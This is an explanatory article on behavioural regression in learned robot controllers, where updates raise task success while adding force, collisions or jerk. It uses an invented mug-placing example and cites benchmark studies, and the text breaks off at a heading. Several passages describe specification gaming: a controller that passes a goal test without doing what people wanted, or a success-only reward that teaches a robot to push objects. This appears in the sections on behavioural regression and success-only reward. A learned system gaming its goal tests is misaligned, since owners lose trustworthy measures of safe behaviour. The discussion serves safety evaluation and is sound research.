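# Behavioural regression in improved robot controllers: higher success with riskier behaviour

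## How robot controllers are updated, scored and logged

A robot controller is the software that turns a robot's observations into movements. Engineers often change it by adjusting a setting, adding training data or swapping in a different neural network, and each fixed release counts as a version. Before a new version replaces the old one, someone normally runs it on a set of tasks and counts how many it finishes. That count can rise even as the robot starts to push harder, retry too often or carry on when it should have stopped. A behavioural regression occurs when a new version finishes at least as many tasks on average as the old one but moves less safely in identifiable cases.

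In this invented example, with invented numbers, a robot arm has to pick a mug off a table and set it upright on a shelf 40 cm higher. The arm has a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist, another beside the table, and a force sensor in the wrist. An old controller does the job now, and the engineers want to install a new one.

### The sensing and acting loop

A controller repeats the same loop many times a second. It reads the sensors, computes a movement and sends it to the motors.

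*RoboCasa* (Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues, 2024) describes such a loop for a simulated arm on a wheeled base that does kitchen tasks. Each observation consists of three camera images (one from the hand and two from the sides of the workspace), the position and orientation of the hand, and the position of the base. The controller takes the last ten observations and an instruction in words, and outputs the next ten movements. The robot carries out only the first of these before the controller computes ten new ones. The simulated robot runs at 20 cycles a second, so new observations can change the movement every 50 milliseconds. The same researchers also tried a design that carries out eight movements before it computes again. At the same rate, those eight movements take 0.4 seconds, and nothing that happens at the hand during that time can change them.

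The controller's inputs do not include contact force. If the hand hits a cupboard door, the collision shows up only in the images and as a lag between the hand's position and its target.

The outputs are usually small displacements of the hand, which a second piece of software converts into joint torques. The simulated RoboCasa arm does this with operational space control, a standard method that calculates the torques needed to produce a desired hand motion. The robot's behaviour depends on both pieces of software, so a change to either one makes a new version.

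### Hand-tuned and learned controllers

With a hand-tuned controller, an engineer writes the rule and picks the numbers in it. A very common rule pulls the hand towards its target like a spring with a damper:

$$F = K_p\,(x_{\text{target}} - x) - K_d\,v$$

$x$ is the position of the hand, $v$ is its velocity and $F$ is the force that the motors should produce. The constants $K_p$ and $K_d$ are the gains. If $K_p$ is 500 newtons per metre and the edge of a shelf holds the hand 2 cm short of its target, the formula gives a steady push of 10 newtons. Doubling $K_p$ makes the arm stiffer and raises the push to 20 newtons. An engineer can therefore tell from the formula, before the robot moves, that a stiffer arm will follow its targets more closely in free space but push harder on anything in its way.

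A learned controller, usually called a "policy", replaces most of that rule with a neural network whose internal numbers (weights) are set during training. The main part of the RoboCasa network alone has about 20 million trainable weights, and nobody can tell from reading them how hard the robot will push.

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take images and an instruction and output movements. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) write such a model as a probability distribution $p(A_T \mid O_t)$, which gives the probability of each sequence of coming actions $A_T$ given the present observation $O_t$. The observation includes the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. In RLinf's *RL with RoboCasa Benchmark*, a guide to training one of these models, the input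 is two images of 224 by 224 pixels, 25 numbers for the robot's state and a sentence. The output is 12 numbers for the displacement and rotation of the arm, the gripper, the wheeled base and a choice of mode.

There are two main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, people steer the robot through the task and the network learns to reproduce what they did. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

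$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t}),\, a_t\big)\Big]$$

where $o_{\le t}$ stands for the observations up to time $t$, $a_t$ for the demonstrator's action at that time, and $\mathcal{L}$ for a penalty on the mismatch. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, a benchmark of tabletop tasks, supply 50 demonstrations per task for this purpose, which human experts recorded with a six-axis 3D mouse.

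Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The robot attempts the task many times, software gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more probable. In the version that Liu and colleagues write down, the policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} g(s_t)\Big]$$

where $H$ is the time limit and $g(s_t)$ equals 1 if the state of the world at time $t$ meets the goal and 0 otherwise. (They then train by imitation after all, because so sparse a reward makes reinforcement learning difficult.) A careful demonstrator influences the cloning formula through $a_t$. The reinforcement formula contains only the goal.

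### Where a new version comes from

The smallest update is a retuned gain, which changes one number that a colleague can check.

A larger update comes from training on more demonstrations. For RoboCasa, four people recorded 50 demonstrations for each of 25 basic tasks, 1,250 in all. The researchers judged that too few, so they generated more with MimicGen, a program that cuts a demonstration into segments, each tied to one object. It shifts every segment to fit the object's position in a new scene, joins the segments and has the simulated robot replay the result. It kept only the replays that completed the task, which left 3,000 demonstrations for each of 24 tasks. RoboCasa's larger successor, *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), offers 612 hours of human demonstrations and 1,615 hours of generated ones.

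Few teams now train a robot controller from scratch. The RoboCasa365 experiments start with publicly released networks, including π0 and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from NVIDIA, and continue training them on kitchen data, which is called fine-tuning. One experiment has four training phases with increasingly long tasks. Each phase starts from the network that the previous phase produced and yields a new version.

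Developers often train a controller to imitate demonstrations, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for success. For example, RLinf's guide starts with a π0 network already fine-tuned on demonstrations and trains it further to close a kitchen drawer, with a reward for completing the task.

Last, a team can replace the checkpoint, which is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment in training. The replacement is sometimes an entirely different model, but often it is another checkpoint from the same training run, and someone has to choose which one. Liu and colleagues train the network on the demonstrations for 50 passes, test it after every fifth pass, and keep the checkpoint with the best success rate. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means they have already selected the version for its success rate before anyone compares it with a predecessor.

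In the constructed mug example, the engineers started from the old controller's weights, added demonstrations, and then ran reinforcement learning with a reward for each mug that ended up on the shelf. Both versions use the same arm, gripper, cameras and software for computing joint torques.

### The goal test and the timeout

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, a stop or a timeout. Benchmarks score each rollout with a goal test, a yes-or-no check on the state of the world.

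LIBERO's goal tests are simple statements about objects, such as Open(X) or In(A, B), joined with "and". For the instruction to open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it, the test checks that the top drawer is open and that the bowl is in it. The simulation ends as soon as both are true. If either is still false after 600 steps, the rollout is a failure. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of longer household activities, also uses a goal condition and a step limit.

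The success rate is the share of rollouts that meet the goal test before the timeout. More rollouts per task give it finer resolution. Liu and colleagues ran 20 per task, so each rollout changes a task's score by five percentage points. *GIFT* (2026), a more recent fine-tuning paper, uses 50 rollouts for each of 40 LIBERO tasks (four groups of ten), so each rollout counts for two points.

LIBERO has 130 tasks. A hundred vary the objects, the layout and the goal together, and the other thirty form three groups of ten that each vary only one of these. In the spatial group, the robot must always put a bowl on a plate, but only location distinguishes the correct bowl from an identical one. RoboCasa, which is closer to the mug example, has 100 tasks in 120 simulated kitchens. Of these tasks, 25 are basic, such as moving an object from the counter into an open cabinet or setting a mug under a coffee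 machine, and 75 combine several skills in sequence. RoboCasa365 extends this to 365 tasks and 2,500 training kitchens, and a few of its tasks have 15 or more parts.

Both benchmarks vary the starting scene within limits. In LIBERO's drawer task, the bowl starts within a square 5 cm across. The original RoboCasa tests vary more. They use objects that were absent from the training data, and two of the five test kitchens have unfamiliar styles. A controller's nominal conditions are the ordinary conditions for which engineers tuned it. For the mug task, these are a clear shelf, steady light, camera images that arrive on time and a mug that starts within a hand's breadth of its usual place.

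This kind of goal test ignores nearly everything that happens along the way, including how fast the arm moved, what it struck and how many times it tried, because the function $g$ takes only the state at one instant. A mug that reaches the shelf after 50 steps scores the same as one that gets there after 590 steps, on the fourth try. Rasouli and colleagues complain that BEHAVIOR-1K counts only the final states of the target objects, so a robot can drop a knife or run into the furniture and still get full credit. The same omission can affect training data. MimicGen kept demonstrations because they completed the task, and Nasiriany and colleagues acknowledge that many of the RoboCasa demonstrations contained jerky motions and collisions.

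Some goal tests are stricter. In the cube-picking task of ManiSkill's *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks*, the cube must be within 2.5 cm of its target and the robot must be practically motionless, but the test does not limit the path the robot takes.

### What a trace contains

The missing information is in the trace, the time-stamped record of a rollout. The rows below are from a constructed trace of the new controller. The full trace has 20 rows per second. "Contact force" is the force between the table or shelf and the gripper or mug. The arm's software gives a warning when this force exceeds 20 newtons.

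| Time (s) | Gripper speed (m/s) | Contact force (N) | Attempt | Warning | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 | none | no |
| 2.4 | 0.03 | 2 | 1 | none | no |
| 5.1 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 | none | no |
| 6.3 | 0.22 | 27 | 1 | force above 20 N | no |
| 7.0 | 0.18 | 0 | 1 | none | no |
| 7.6 | 0.20 | 0 | 2 | none | no |
| 8.9 | 0.06 | 6 | 2 | none | no |
| 9.6 | 0.00 | 0 | 2 | none | yes, goal met |

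The gripper grasps the mug at 2.4 seconds and lifts it. At 6.3 seconds the mug hits the edge of the shelf with a force of 27 newtons. The arm backs away, approaches again slightly higher and puts the mug down, and the goal test passes at 9.6 seconds. This rollout counts the same toward the success rate as one in which the mug never touched the edge.

A learned policy usually contains no explicit "retry" command, so the engineers have to define an attempt from the motion. In this log, a new attempt begins when the gripper has backed at least 5 cm away from the shelf and then moves towards it again. The stop column needs a reason as well as a yes or no, because a robot that halts after a warning and a robot that runs out of time both leave the mug off the shelf. An impact can be over in less time than one row covers, so a physical robot should log the highest force since the previous row. In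 simulation, even that value can understate a short peak, because *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the physics engine under these benchmarks computes contact once per step and smooths out short peaks.

A simulator has the advantage of holding the exact position of every object. Fan and colleagues use this to record, for ordinary LIBERO and RoboCasa365 rollouts, how far the arm pushed objects unrelated to the task, how much a held object tilted or slipped, how hard the joints worked, and whether the arm touched itself. They leave the tasks and the goal tests unchanged. On a physical arm, measuring each of these quantities requires a suitable sensor or camera.

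Suppose the engineers run both mug controllers from the same 100 starting positions in nominal conditions, and the old one places 84 mugs while the new one places 93. These figures are invented, but a team with similar real results would be pleased. The engineers would still have to decide what else they need to know before they let the new controller replace the old one.

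## What counts as a behavioural regression

The engineers know that the new controller places more mugs. To judge whether it also behaves worse, they must first decide what counts as worse behaviour in a trace.

Programmers call it a "regression" when an update makes something worse. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, apply the term to robots whose skills come as replaceable software modules. They describe a behavioural regression as a case where the new version does better in some ordinary cases but shows more aggressive trajectories, excessive retries, longer unsafe continuation or unstable traces. Unsafe continuation means the robot keeps moving after a hazard or failure was detectable and a safer stop was available.

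An engineer can use that list to decide where to look, but comparing two versions takes a test with a yes-or-no answer. A workable one has two conditions:

$$\bar S_{\text{new}} \ge \bar S_{\text{old}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{new}}(G) > R_{\text{old}}(G) + \delta$$

$\bar S$ is the success rate over the whole test set. $G$ is a group of test cases, and $R(G)$ is the rate of some unwanted event in that group, such as a contact force above 20 newtons. $\delta$ is the increase in $R(G)$ the engineers will tolerate.

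The engineers have to choose $R$, $G$ and $\delta$ before they see the results. A learned controller rarely does the same thing twice, so if they ran the old version twice on the same cases, some rollouts would go worse the second time. Anyone who selected those cases afterwards could find a "regression" in software that had not changed. $G$ therefore has to be a group that someone can describe without knowing the outcomes, such as all the cases in which camera images arrive late, or every case.

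Choosing $R$ requires some knowledge of the task. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, warns against relying on generic collision counts because many hazards come from physical relations specific to one task. For example, an arm must touch a mug to pick it up, but the mug may chip if it presses against the edge of the shelf.

### What averages leave out

Qin and colleagues compare versions by a behavioural signature, a vector of six averages that they compute from the traces:

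$$B = (s,\ t,\ r,\ v,\ a,\ c)$$

Here $s$ is the success rate, $t$ the execution time, $r$ the number of retries, $v$ the frequency of policy violations, $a$ the frequency of anomalies and $c$ how often a run triggers the recovery routine. They then calculate a drift $\Delta_B = d(B_{\text{old}}, B_{\text{new}})$. They consider an upgrade suspicious if it raises success while sharply worsening the safety-critical entries. They need that extra condition because an ordinary distance between two vectors also grows when a version gets better.

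The signature is much more informative than a success rate and would reveal a problem in many real cases, but two versions with the same six averages can still behave very differently. Suppose, in another invented comparison, that both mug controllers break a safety rule in 30 of 200 cases. The old controller's violations are spread evenly, so 6 of them fall among the 40 cases with late camera images. The new controller's violations all fall among those 40 cases. Both versions have an average violation rate of 15%, but the rate with late images has risen from 15% to 75%. If the camera network in the real kitchen is slow every afternoon, the engineers have a serious problem that the average does not show.

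The average number of retries can also hide risky behaviour. A controller that retries once in 60 of 200 cases averages 0.3 retries per case. So does one that retries 12 times in each of 5 cases, but only the second is likely to hit a mug against the shelf repeatedly.

The signature also does not record how severe a violation was. Fan and colleagues give the example of two successful rollouts with a force limit of 200 newtons, one peaking at 201 newtons and the other at 500. A count of violations does not distinguish them. Qin and colleagues concede that their vector does not capture rare events, the shape of a trajectory or complicated dependencies over time. A team can recover most of this information by keeping the result, peak force and number of attempts for every case.

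### The mug controllers on 200 matched cases

The engineers in the constructed example run both controllers on 200 matched cases. Both controllers start each case from the same state and, where possible, with the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a simulation. A hundred cases use the nominal starting positions from before. The other hundred are harder, with late images, clutter on the shelf or a mug far from its usual place.

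Every rollout gets two labels, one for whether it met the goal test and one for whether it broke any safety rule, such as the 20-newton limit on contact force. This gives four possible outcomes, the same four that *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses to score robot policies. All the figures below are invented.

| | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 144 | 148 |
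| Unsafe success | 16 | 30 |
| Safe failure | 26 | 11 |
| Unsafe failure | 14 | 11 |
| **Success rate** | 80% | 89% |
| **Safe successes, of all rollouts** | 72% | 74% |
| **Unsafe rollouts, of all rollouts** | 15% | 20.5% |
| **Unsafe successes, of all successes** | 10% | 16.9% |

The new controller had 30 unsafe successes, including the rollout in which the mug hit the shelf at 27 newtons but still ended up in its place.

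By the two-condition test this is a behavioural regression, with $G$ as all 200 cases and any $\delta$ below 5.5 percentage points. Success went up and so did the share of rollouts that broke a rule. The old controller was safe in 170 cases and the new one in 159, so there must be at least 11 cases that only the old controller handled safely. There could be as many as 41, if the two versions never broke a rule in the same case. The totals cannot settle this, and the engineers have to go through the pairs. (An increase of 11 unsafe rollouts in 200 could also owe something to luck, which takes a statistical test to judge.)

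Measuring the rate of safe successes instead of the success rate can still miss a behavioural regression. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for household manipulation, defines improvement as a higher probability that a rollout both succeeds and stays safe. By this measure, the new mug controller looks slightly better than the old one, with a score of 74% compared with 72%.

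A safe failure and an unsafe success both score zero, so trading one for the other does not affect the score. It should, because an arm that stops short of the shelf with the mug still in its gripper wastes a few seconds, while an arm that rams the shelf can break something. The new controller has 15 fewer safe failures and 18 more successes, of which 4 are safe and 14 are unsafe.

More elaborate single scores can have the same flaw. Lyu and colleagues offer one that gives a safe success less credit the more risk the robot took, but safe failures and unsafe successes both still score zero. They use it only as a secondary summary and base their main analysis on the four outcomes. Peng and colleagues also publish violation rates alongside their safe-success rate.

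Reporting safe success alongside success shows how often a robot causes damage while completing its task. In a door-opening task from *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark that simulates damage, the robot succeeded in 92% of rollouts but did so without damaging anything in only 32%, so about 65% of its successes involved damage. These two percentages don't show whether the failed rollouts also caused damage.

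*LEASH* (2026), which evaluates the safety of robot agents, counts a run as harmful if it meets the criterion for harm, whether or not the robot also finished the task. The main score is the share of harmful runs. If every broken rule counted as harm, the mug controllers' score would rise from 15% to 20.5%, clearly showing the regression. A robot that never moved would do very well on this score, so *LEASH* also includes the rate of safe successes.

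### Problems that resemble a behavioural regression

If the new controller had placed only 140 mugs, that would be an ordinary performance loss, which anyone would notice from the success rate. The controller might also have a safety problem, but nobody would be tempted to install it.

A defect that both versions share is not a regression either, however dangerous it is. If both controllers struck the shelf in the same 16 cases, a comparison would show no difference. The old controller in the example was unsafe in 30 of 200 rollouts. Matching it would show only that the update made nothing worse, so a team also needs absolute limits on unsafe behaviour.

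Drift happens when a robot's hardware or surroundings change but its software stays the same. For example, a controller that worked in spring may be hitting the shelf by autumn because the gripper's rubber pads have worn smooth or someone has knocked the side camera. Engineers can check by putting the old version back. If the collisions continue, the update did not cause them. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposed benchmark for robot systems, measures drift, recovery from failure and the safety of upgrades separately.

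An update can also make the controller incompatible with the rest of the robot. If the new mug controller sends its movements in millimetres and the torque software reads them as centimetres, the arm will move ten times too far. The trace will look aggressive, but the network is not at fault and a one-line correction fixes the problem. An update can also weaken recovery, meaning the system's ability to stop safely, back out or restore the old version after a failure. The new controller might fail no more often than the old one but leave the arm wedged behind a shelf post, where the standard retreat movement cannot free it. *Governed Capability Evolution* treats interface faults and weakened recovery as separate classes of failure.

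Specification gaming is also different from behavioural regression. It happens when a learned system passes a goal test without doing what people wanted. If the mug test checked only the mug's position, a controller could pass by holding the mug over the shelf and never letting go. Testers can find this fault in a single version, without comparing it to a predecessor. In the constructed example, the new controller does put mugs on the shelf, but it handles them more roughly than the old one did.

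The nearest relative comes from image classification. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied what happens when a company replaces one image classifier with a better one. They call an image a negative flip if the old model labelled it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. The negative flip rate over $N$ images is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\text{new}} \ne y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\big)$$

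where $y_i$ is the true label, $\hat y_i$ is a model's answer and $\mathbf{1}$ counts the images for which both conditions hold.

Negative flips are common even when nothing has obviously gone wrong. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4%, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% if the flips went equally in both directions. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one still produced negative flips on about 3% of the images.

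A new model can have a lower error rate and still produce many flips. Flips can also become less common without a drop in the error rate. In one experiment by Yan and colleagues, the old and new models both had error rates of about 30%, and 6.4% of the images flipped. The researchers then added a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on the images the old model had got right. Flips fell to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed almost the same.

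The idea carries over to robots if "safe" replaces "correct". The 11 to 41 cases that only the old mug controller handled safely are negative flips of this kind. The new controller could finish every task that the old one finished and still be less safe in all of those cases. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) similarly extends negative flips in classifiers from accuracy to robustness. A single flipped rollout may be due to chance, whereas a classifier normally gives the same answer every time it sees the same image.

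### A firmer grip and a faster arm

Some updates are hard to classify. Qin and colleagues describe a grasping skill whose new version succeeds more often but squeezes with 40% more force and skips an optional alignment check before the grasp. The force stays under the hard safety limit, so software that checks each action separately would allow every action. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than measurements, anomalies rise from 5% to 18%. Recovery also gets weaker because the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check.

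A 13-point increase in anomalies makes this a regression under any sensible tolerance. Suppose instead that only the force had increased. The old version of a hypothetical gripper squeezes with 25 newtons, the new one with 35, and the limit is 50. No trace exceeds the limit, but the robustness margin, the distance between the measured force and the limit, has shrunk from 25 newtons to 15.

Lyu and colleagues use a warning band just inside each limit and record when a rollout enters it. This seems the right approach. If only broken rules counted, the engineers would ignore the change in grip, but if any loss of margin counted, they would have to reject nearly every update, since almost any retraining moves some force or distance a little. The result does depend on the width of the band. A 20-newton band would include the new grip but not the old one, while a 10-newton band would include neither.

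The width should come from whatever could use up the margin. Suppose the force sensor can read 5 newtons too low, and a reflex that tightens the grip on a slipping object can add another 12, for a total of 17 newtons. The change counts as a regression if the old grip could absorb that total but the new one cannot.

Most owners would welcome a controller that finishes sooner and passes obstacles at the same distance as before. Whether it is less safe depends on whether it can still stop within that distance. Suppose the arm takes 50 milliseconds to react and then slows at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 2 cm to stop from 0.2 metres per second and 3.75 cm from 0.3. The faster version can therefore stop in time with 10 cm of clearance but not with 3 cm, even though the clearance in the trace is the same as before.

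Lyu and colleagues also count the time steps a robot spends in a warning band, to tell a path that passes close to an obstacle from one that steers away early. That count can mislead here because a faster arm gets through the band in fewer steps, so its score can improve while its chance of stopping gets worse.

### Exposure and propensity

A third mug controller might succeed in 178 of the 200 cases, like the new one, but break a rule in only 10% of its successes, like the old one. It would have about 18 unsafe successes where the old controller had 16. Should this count as a regression, given that the number of unsafe successes rose but their rate did not?

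It helps to separate exposure, how often the robot gets into a position to do harm, from propensity, how likely it is to do harm once there. For successful rollouts,

$$P(\text{success and unsafe}) = P(\text{success}) \times P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{success})$$

The third controller raises only the first factor on the right, while the new controller raises both. If 10% of the new controller's 178 successes had been unsafe, as with the old controller, it would have had about 18 unsafe successes, but it had 30. So about 2 of its 14 additional unsafe successes come from succeeding more often, and about 12 come from a greater tendency to break rules.

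Exposure and propensity can move in opposite directions in real experiments. Peng and colleagues trained a model called π0.5 further on demonstrations that had passed their safety checks. Before that training, the robot engaged with the objects in its task in 41% of rollouts and violated a safety rule in 54% of those. Afterwards, it engaged in 84% and violated a rule in 21% of those. Exposure doubled, while propensity fell by more than half. Violations therefore occurred in about 22% of all rollouts before the training and 18% after, a modest improvement that hides how much the behaviour changed. Models without the further training had looked about 80% safe largely because they often did nothing.

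The third controller is better described as having increased exposure than as having regressed, and the additional unsafe events should be reported alongside that description. There is still a fair case for calling it a regression, because the owner will find slightly more chipped mugs whatever the conditional probabilities are, and that matters when deciding whether to install it. But if behaviour were judged by the number of unsafe events, a robot that never left its resting position would beat every working one, and almost any gain in competence would count as a fault.

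This excuse should not cover exposure to risk that the controller creates unnecessarily. If each approach to the shelf is as risky as before but the new version makes three approaches where one would do, the robot is behaving worse, because the task does not require the two extra approaches.

More success does not necessarily bring more unsafe events. In the constructed table, 14 of the old controller's 40 failures were unsafe, or 35%, against 10% of its successes. If the third controller kept both percentages, turning failures into successes would reduce the total from 30 unsafe events to about 26, made up of about 18 unsafe successes and 8 unsafe failures. If the unsafe share of successes stays constant, the total rises only if the failures that disappear were mostly harmless, such as an arm that stopped well short of the shelf. This cannot justify the new controller's results. Half of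 its failures were unsafe, though that figure is rough because there were only 22 failures.

Counting only unsafe successes can make a controller that often fails look safer than it is. Among the 18 policies that Fan and colleagues tested on LIBERO's tabletop tasks, OpenVLA-7B had the lowest rate of unsafe successes, at 10.8% of rollouts. But it broke a safety rule in 22.6% of all rollouts, so more than half of its unsafe rollouts were failures.

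The number of successes is an awkward denominator because it depends on the same behaviour the engineers are trying to judge. A version that reaches the shelf in harder cases may have a higher share of unsafe successes only because those cases are harder. Engagement, as Peng and colleagues use the term, is less affected because it does not depend on how the rollout ends. For the mug task, the engineers could count the matched cases in which both controllers bring the mug within 10 cm of the shelf, and compare how often each controller breaks a rule after that point.

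## Why success can rise while risk rises

In the constructed example, the new mug controller succeeds more often than the old one and also breaks more safety rules. That may seem odd, because an arm that has become better at placing mugs ought to hit the shelf less. A short argument explains how both can happen at once:

1. The goal test ignores force and clearance, and it ignores duration as long as the robot finishes before the timeout.
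2. Training and tuning improve whatever the engineers score.
3. Some ways of scoring higher use more force, leave less clearance or keep the robot in contact for longer.

An update can therefore raise both the success rate and the risk. This does not always happen, because only some ways of scoring higher add risk. For example, if the gentlest way to place a mug is also the most reliable, the same training will make the arm gentler.

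### How well the premises hold

The goal tests in LIBERO and RoboCasa do not measure force, but if the arm hits the shelf hard enough to knock over the mug, the rollout still fails. Some tests also include a crude safety limit. *Beyond Policy Patches* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers on physical arms and counted a rollout that ended in a safety abort as a failure. A rule like this penalises the worst collisions but does not distinguish among milder ones.

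The claim about training fits reinforcement learning best. In one set of experiments in *π_RL* (2025), the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses the same kind of reward and gives its aim as maximising the success rate. Such training can work very well. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) raised average success on 12 simulated two-armed tasks from 38.3% to 68.8%. (It needs some initial success to build on. A network that never succeeded beforehand still scored 0% afterwards.)

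Imitation learning makes a controller match its demonstrator more closely, but that match may have little to do with success or safety. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student's post on the forum LessWrong, describes an example. The network's prediction error on unseen data, which training was meant to reduce, kept falling, while the robot mostly jittered in place and occasionally jerked violently. The network had learned to continue whatever motion was under way. This was not a behavioural regression, because success did not rise.

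Whether a higher success rate comes with more risk depends on the task. For each of 58 simulated tasks, Fan and colleagues identified the safest policy, meaning the one with the lowest share of unsafe successes. On 32 tasks, that policy broke no rules in any of its successes. On four tasks, even the safest policy broke a rule in more than half of its successes. Either those tasks require rough contact or the rules are too strict for them.

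### Reward for success alone

The training method in *SimpleVLA-RL* shows how a success-only reward treats rough and gentle behaviour. The robot makes eight attempts from the same starting state. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0, and the software compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if $A_i$ is negative. If four of the eight attempts succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every success gets +1 and every failure gets −1. A successful attempt gets +1 whether it sets the mug down softly or bangs it against the shelf first.

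The method discards any group in which all eight attempts succeed, because identical outcomes give it nothing to compare. Once the robot always succeeds from some starting state, training from that state stops, however rough its movements are. The researchers also removed a common penalty for departing from the original network, partly because it might limit exploration. They still cap the size of each training step, but nothing in the objective favours the original way of moving.

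In one task, the robot has to put a can next to a pot, and every demonstration shows the arm grasping the can, lifting it and setting it down. After reinforcement learning, the arm pushed the can across the table instead. The researchers call this "pushcut" and also saw it in a similar placing task. Success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, but they do not report how much of the increase came from pushing.

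*SimpleVLA-RL* presents pushcut as a welcome discovery, and it probably is for a sealed can on an empty table, because pushing avoids the risk of dropping the can. Pushing would be a worse idea with a full cup of coffee, or with a wine glass in the way. Pushcut is good evidence that a success-only reward can change how a robot moves, but the researchers did not measure contact force or count displaced objects, so it cannot show that the change was harmful.

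Jiang and colleagues measured a change in how the robot moved. Their vision-language-action model had learned from demonstrations, and a small network trained by reinforcement learning took over for the difficult phases of each task, such as lining up a peg with its hole. The network received a reward of 1 for completing the phase and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded the hand's average jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, which is high when a movement has many sudden jolts.

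| Task | Success before RL | Success after RL | Jerk before RL (m/s³) | Jerk after RL (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick onto plate | 30.0% | 100% | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| Peg insertion, one arm | 33.3% | 100% | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Grocery bagging | 13.3% | 100% | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Table clearing | 20.0% | 100% | 4.7 | 10.4 |

The original model never succeeded on two other tasks, so there was nothing to compare. Jerk increased by a factor of 1.4 to 3.7 on all four tasks in the table.

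These figures come only from successful rollouts, and the original model had just 4 to 10 successes per task out of 30. The handover between the two networks could also cause jolts, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two other reinforcement learning methods without a handover reached 13.5 and 12.8 on the stick task. Jerk is not contact force, and nobody measured whether the jolts damaged anything. Still, this is a fairly direct case of success and roughness rising together on real hardware.

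The same experiment also shows that the roughness was unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues transferred the small networks' skill back into the large model. At each moment, they generated eight possible actions with the small network and gave more weight to those with higher estimated value, rather than copying the recorded movements. The resulting model succeeded in all 30 trials of every task, with jerk between 3.3 and 5.1 on the four tasks in the table, close to the original large model's.

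Adding the missing quantity to the reward can also help. The researchers behind *OopsieVerse* subtract a penalty for simulated damage:

$$r = R_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{mech}} + d_{\text{therm}} + d_{\text{fluid}})$$

The three $d$ terms measure mechanical, heat and liquid damage, and $w$ sets how heavily damage is penalised. When a robot was trained from scratch to place a plate, it completed the task without damage in almost none of its rollouts with the task reward alone, and in over 80% with the damage penalty. Most of the tasks deliberately include a tempting but damaging shortcut, so the difference may well be smaller on ordinary tasks.

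### Training on pairs of successes

Fan and colleagues tested whether a policy can become safer when success gives no information. They used π0.5, which already succeeded almost every time on LIBERO's ten spatial tasks, and recorded 1,600 rollouts, eight from each of 200 starting states. The policy completed the task in 1,577 rollouts, but in 202 of those it broke a safety rule, almost always by moving an unrelated object more than 5 mm.

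They then matched safe and unsafe successes from the same starting state, which gave 607 pairs. A reward for success could not separate the two rollouts in a pair. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a network to favour one example over another. Their version minimises

$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big\{\beta\,[\Delta(e^+)-\Delta(e^-)]\big\}\Big)+\lambda\,L(e^+)$$

where $e^+$ is the safe rollout, $e^-$ is the unsafe one and $L(e)$ is the network's error in reproducing rollout $e$. $\Delta(e)$ is the change in that error since training began. The first term falls when the network gets better at reproducing the safe rollout relative to the unsafe one. The second keeps it close to the safe rollout, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are fixed weights.

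On 200 test rollouts from new starting states, safety rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. Success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%, a drop of fewer than two rollouts in 200. Safety varied between the runs (94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%), but each was safer than the original.

A control experiment makes the result more convincing. The researchers also trained the original policy on successful rollouts picked at random, and its safety fell slightly, to 84.0%. Training only on safe successes, without pairing them with unsafe ones, raised safety to about 86%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from comparing safe and unsafe successes.

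This supports the idea that the robot behaved unsafely partly because its training did not distinguish safe successes from unsafe ones. It does not show that reinforcement learning had made the policy unsafe, since the original π0.5 had learned by imitation. Nearly all the violations were displaced objects, so it is unclear whether the same method would reduce excessive force.

*OopsieVerse* provides some evidence from a physical arm as well. The researchers trained one policy on demonstrations from people who could not see the simulated damage, and another after removing every demonstration in which an object suffered more than slight damage. Over 20 real trials each, the first policy completed 70% of tasks and the second 75%. Unsafe behaviour, such as spilling water on a laptop, fell from 75% with the first to 15% with the second.

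### Time pressure

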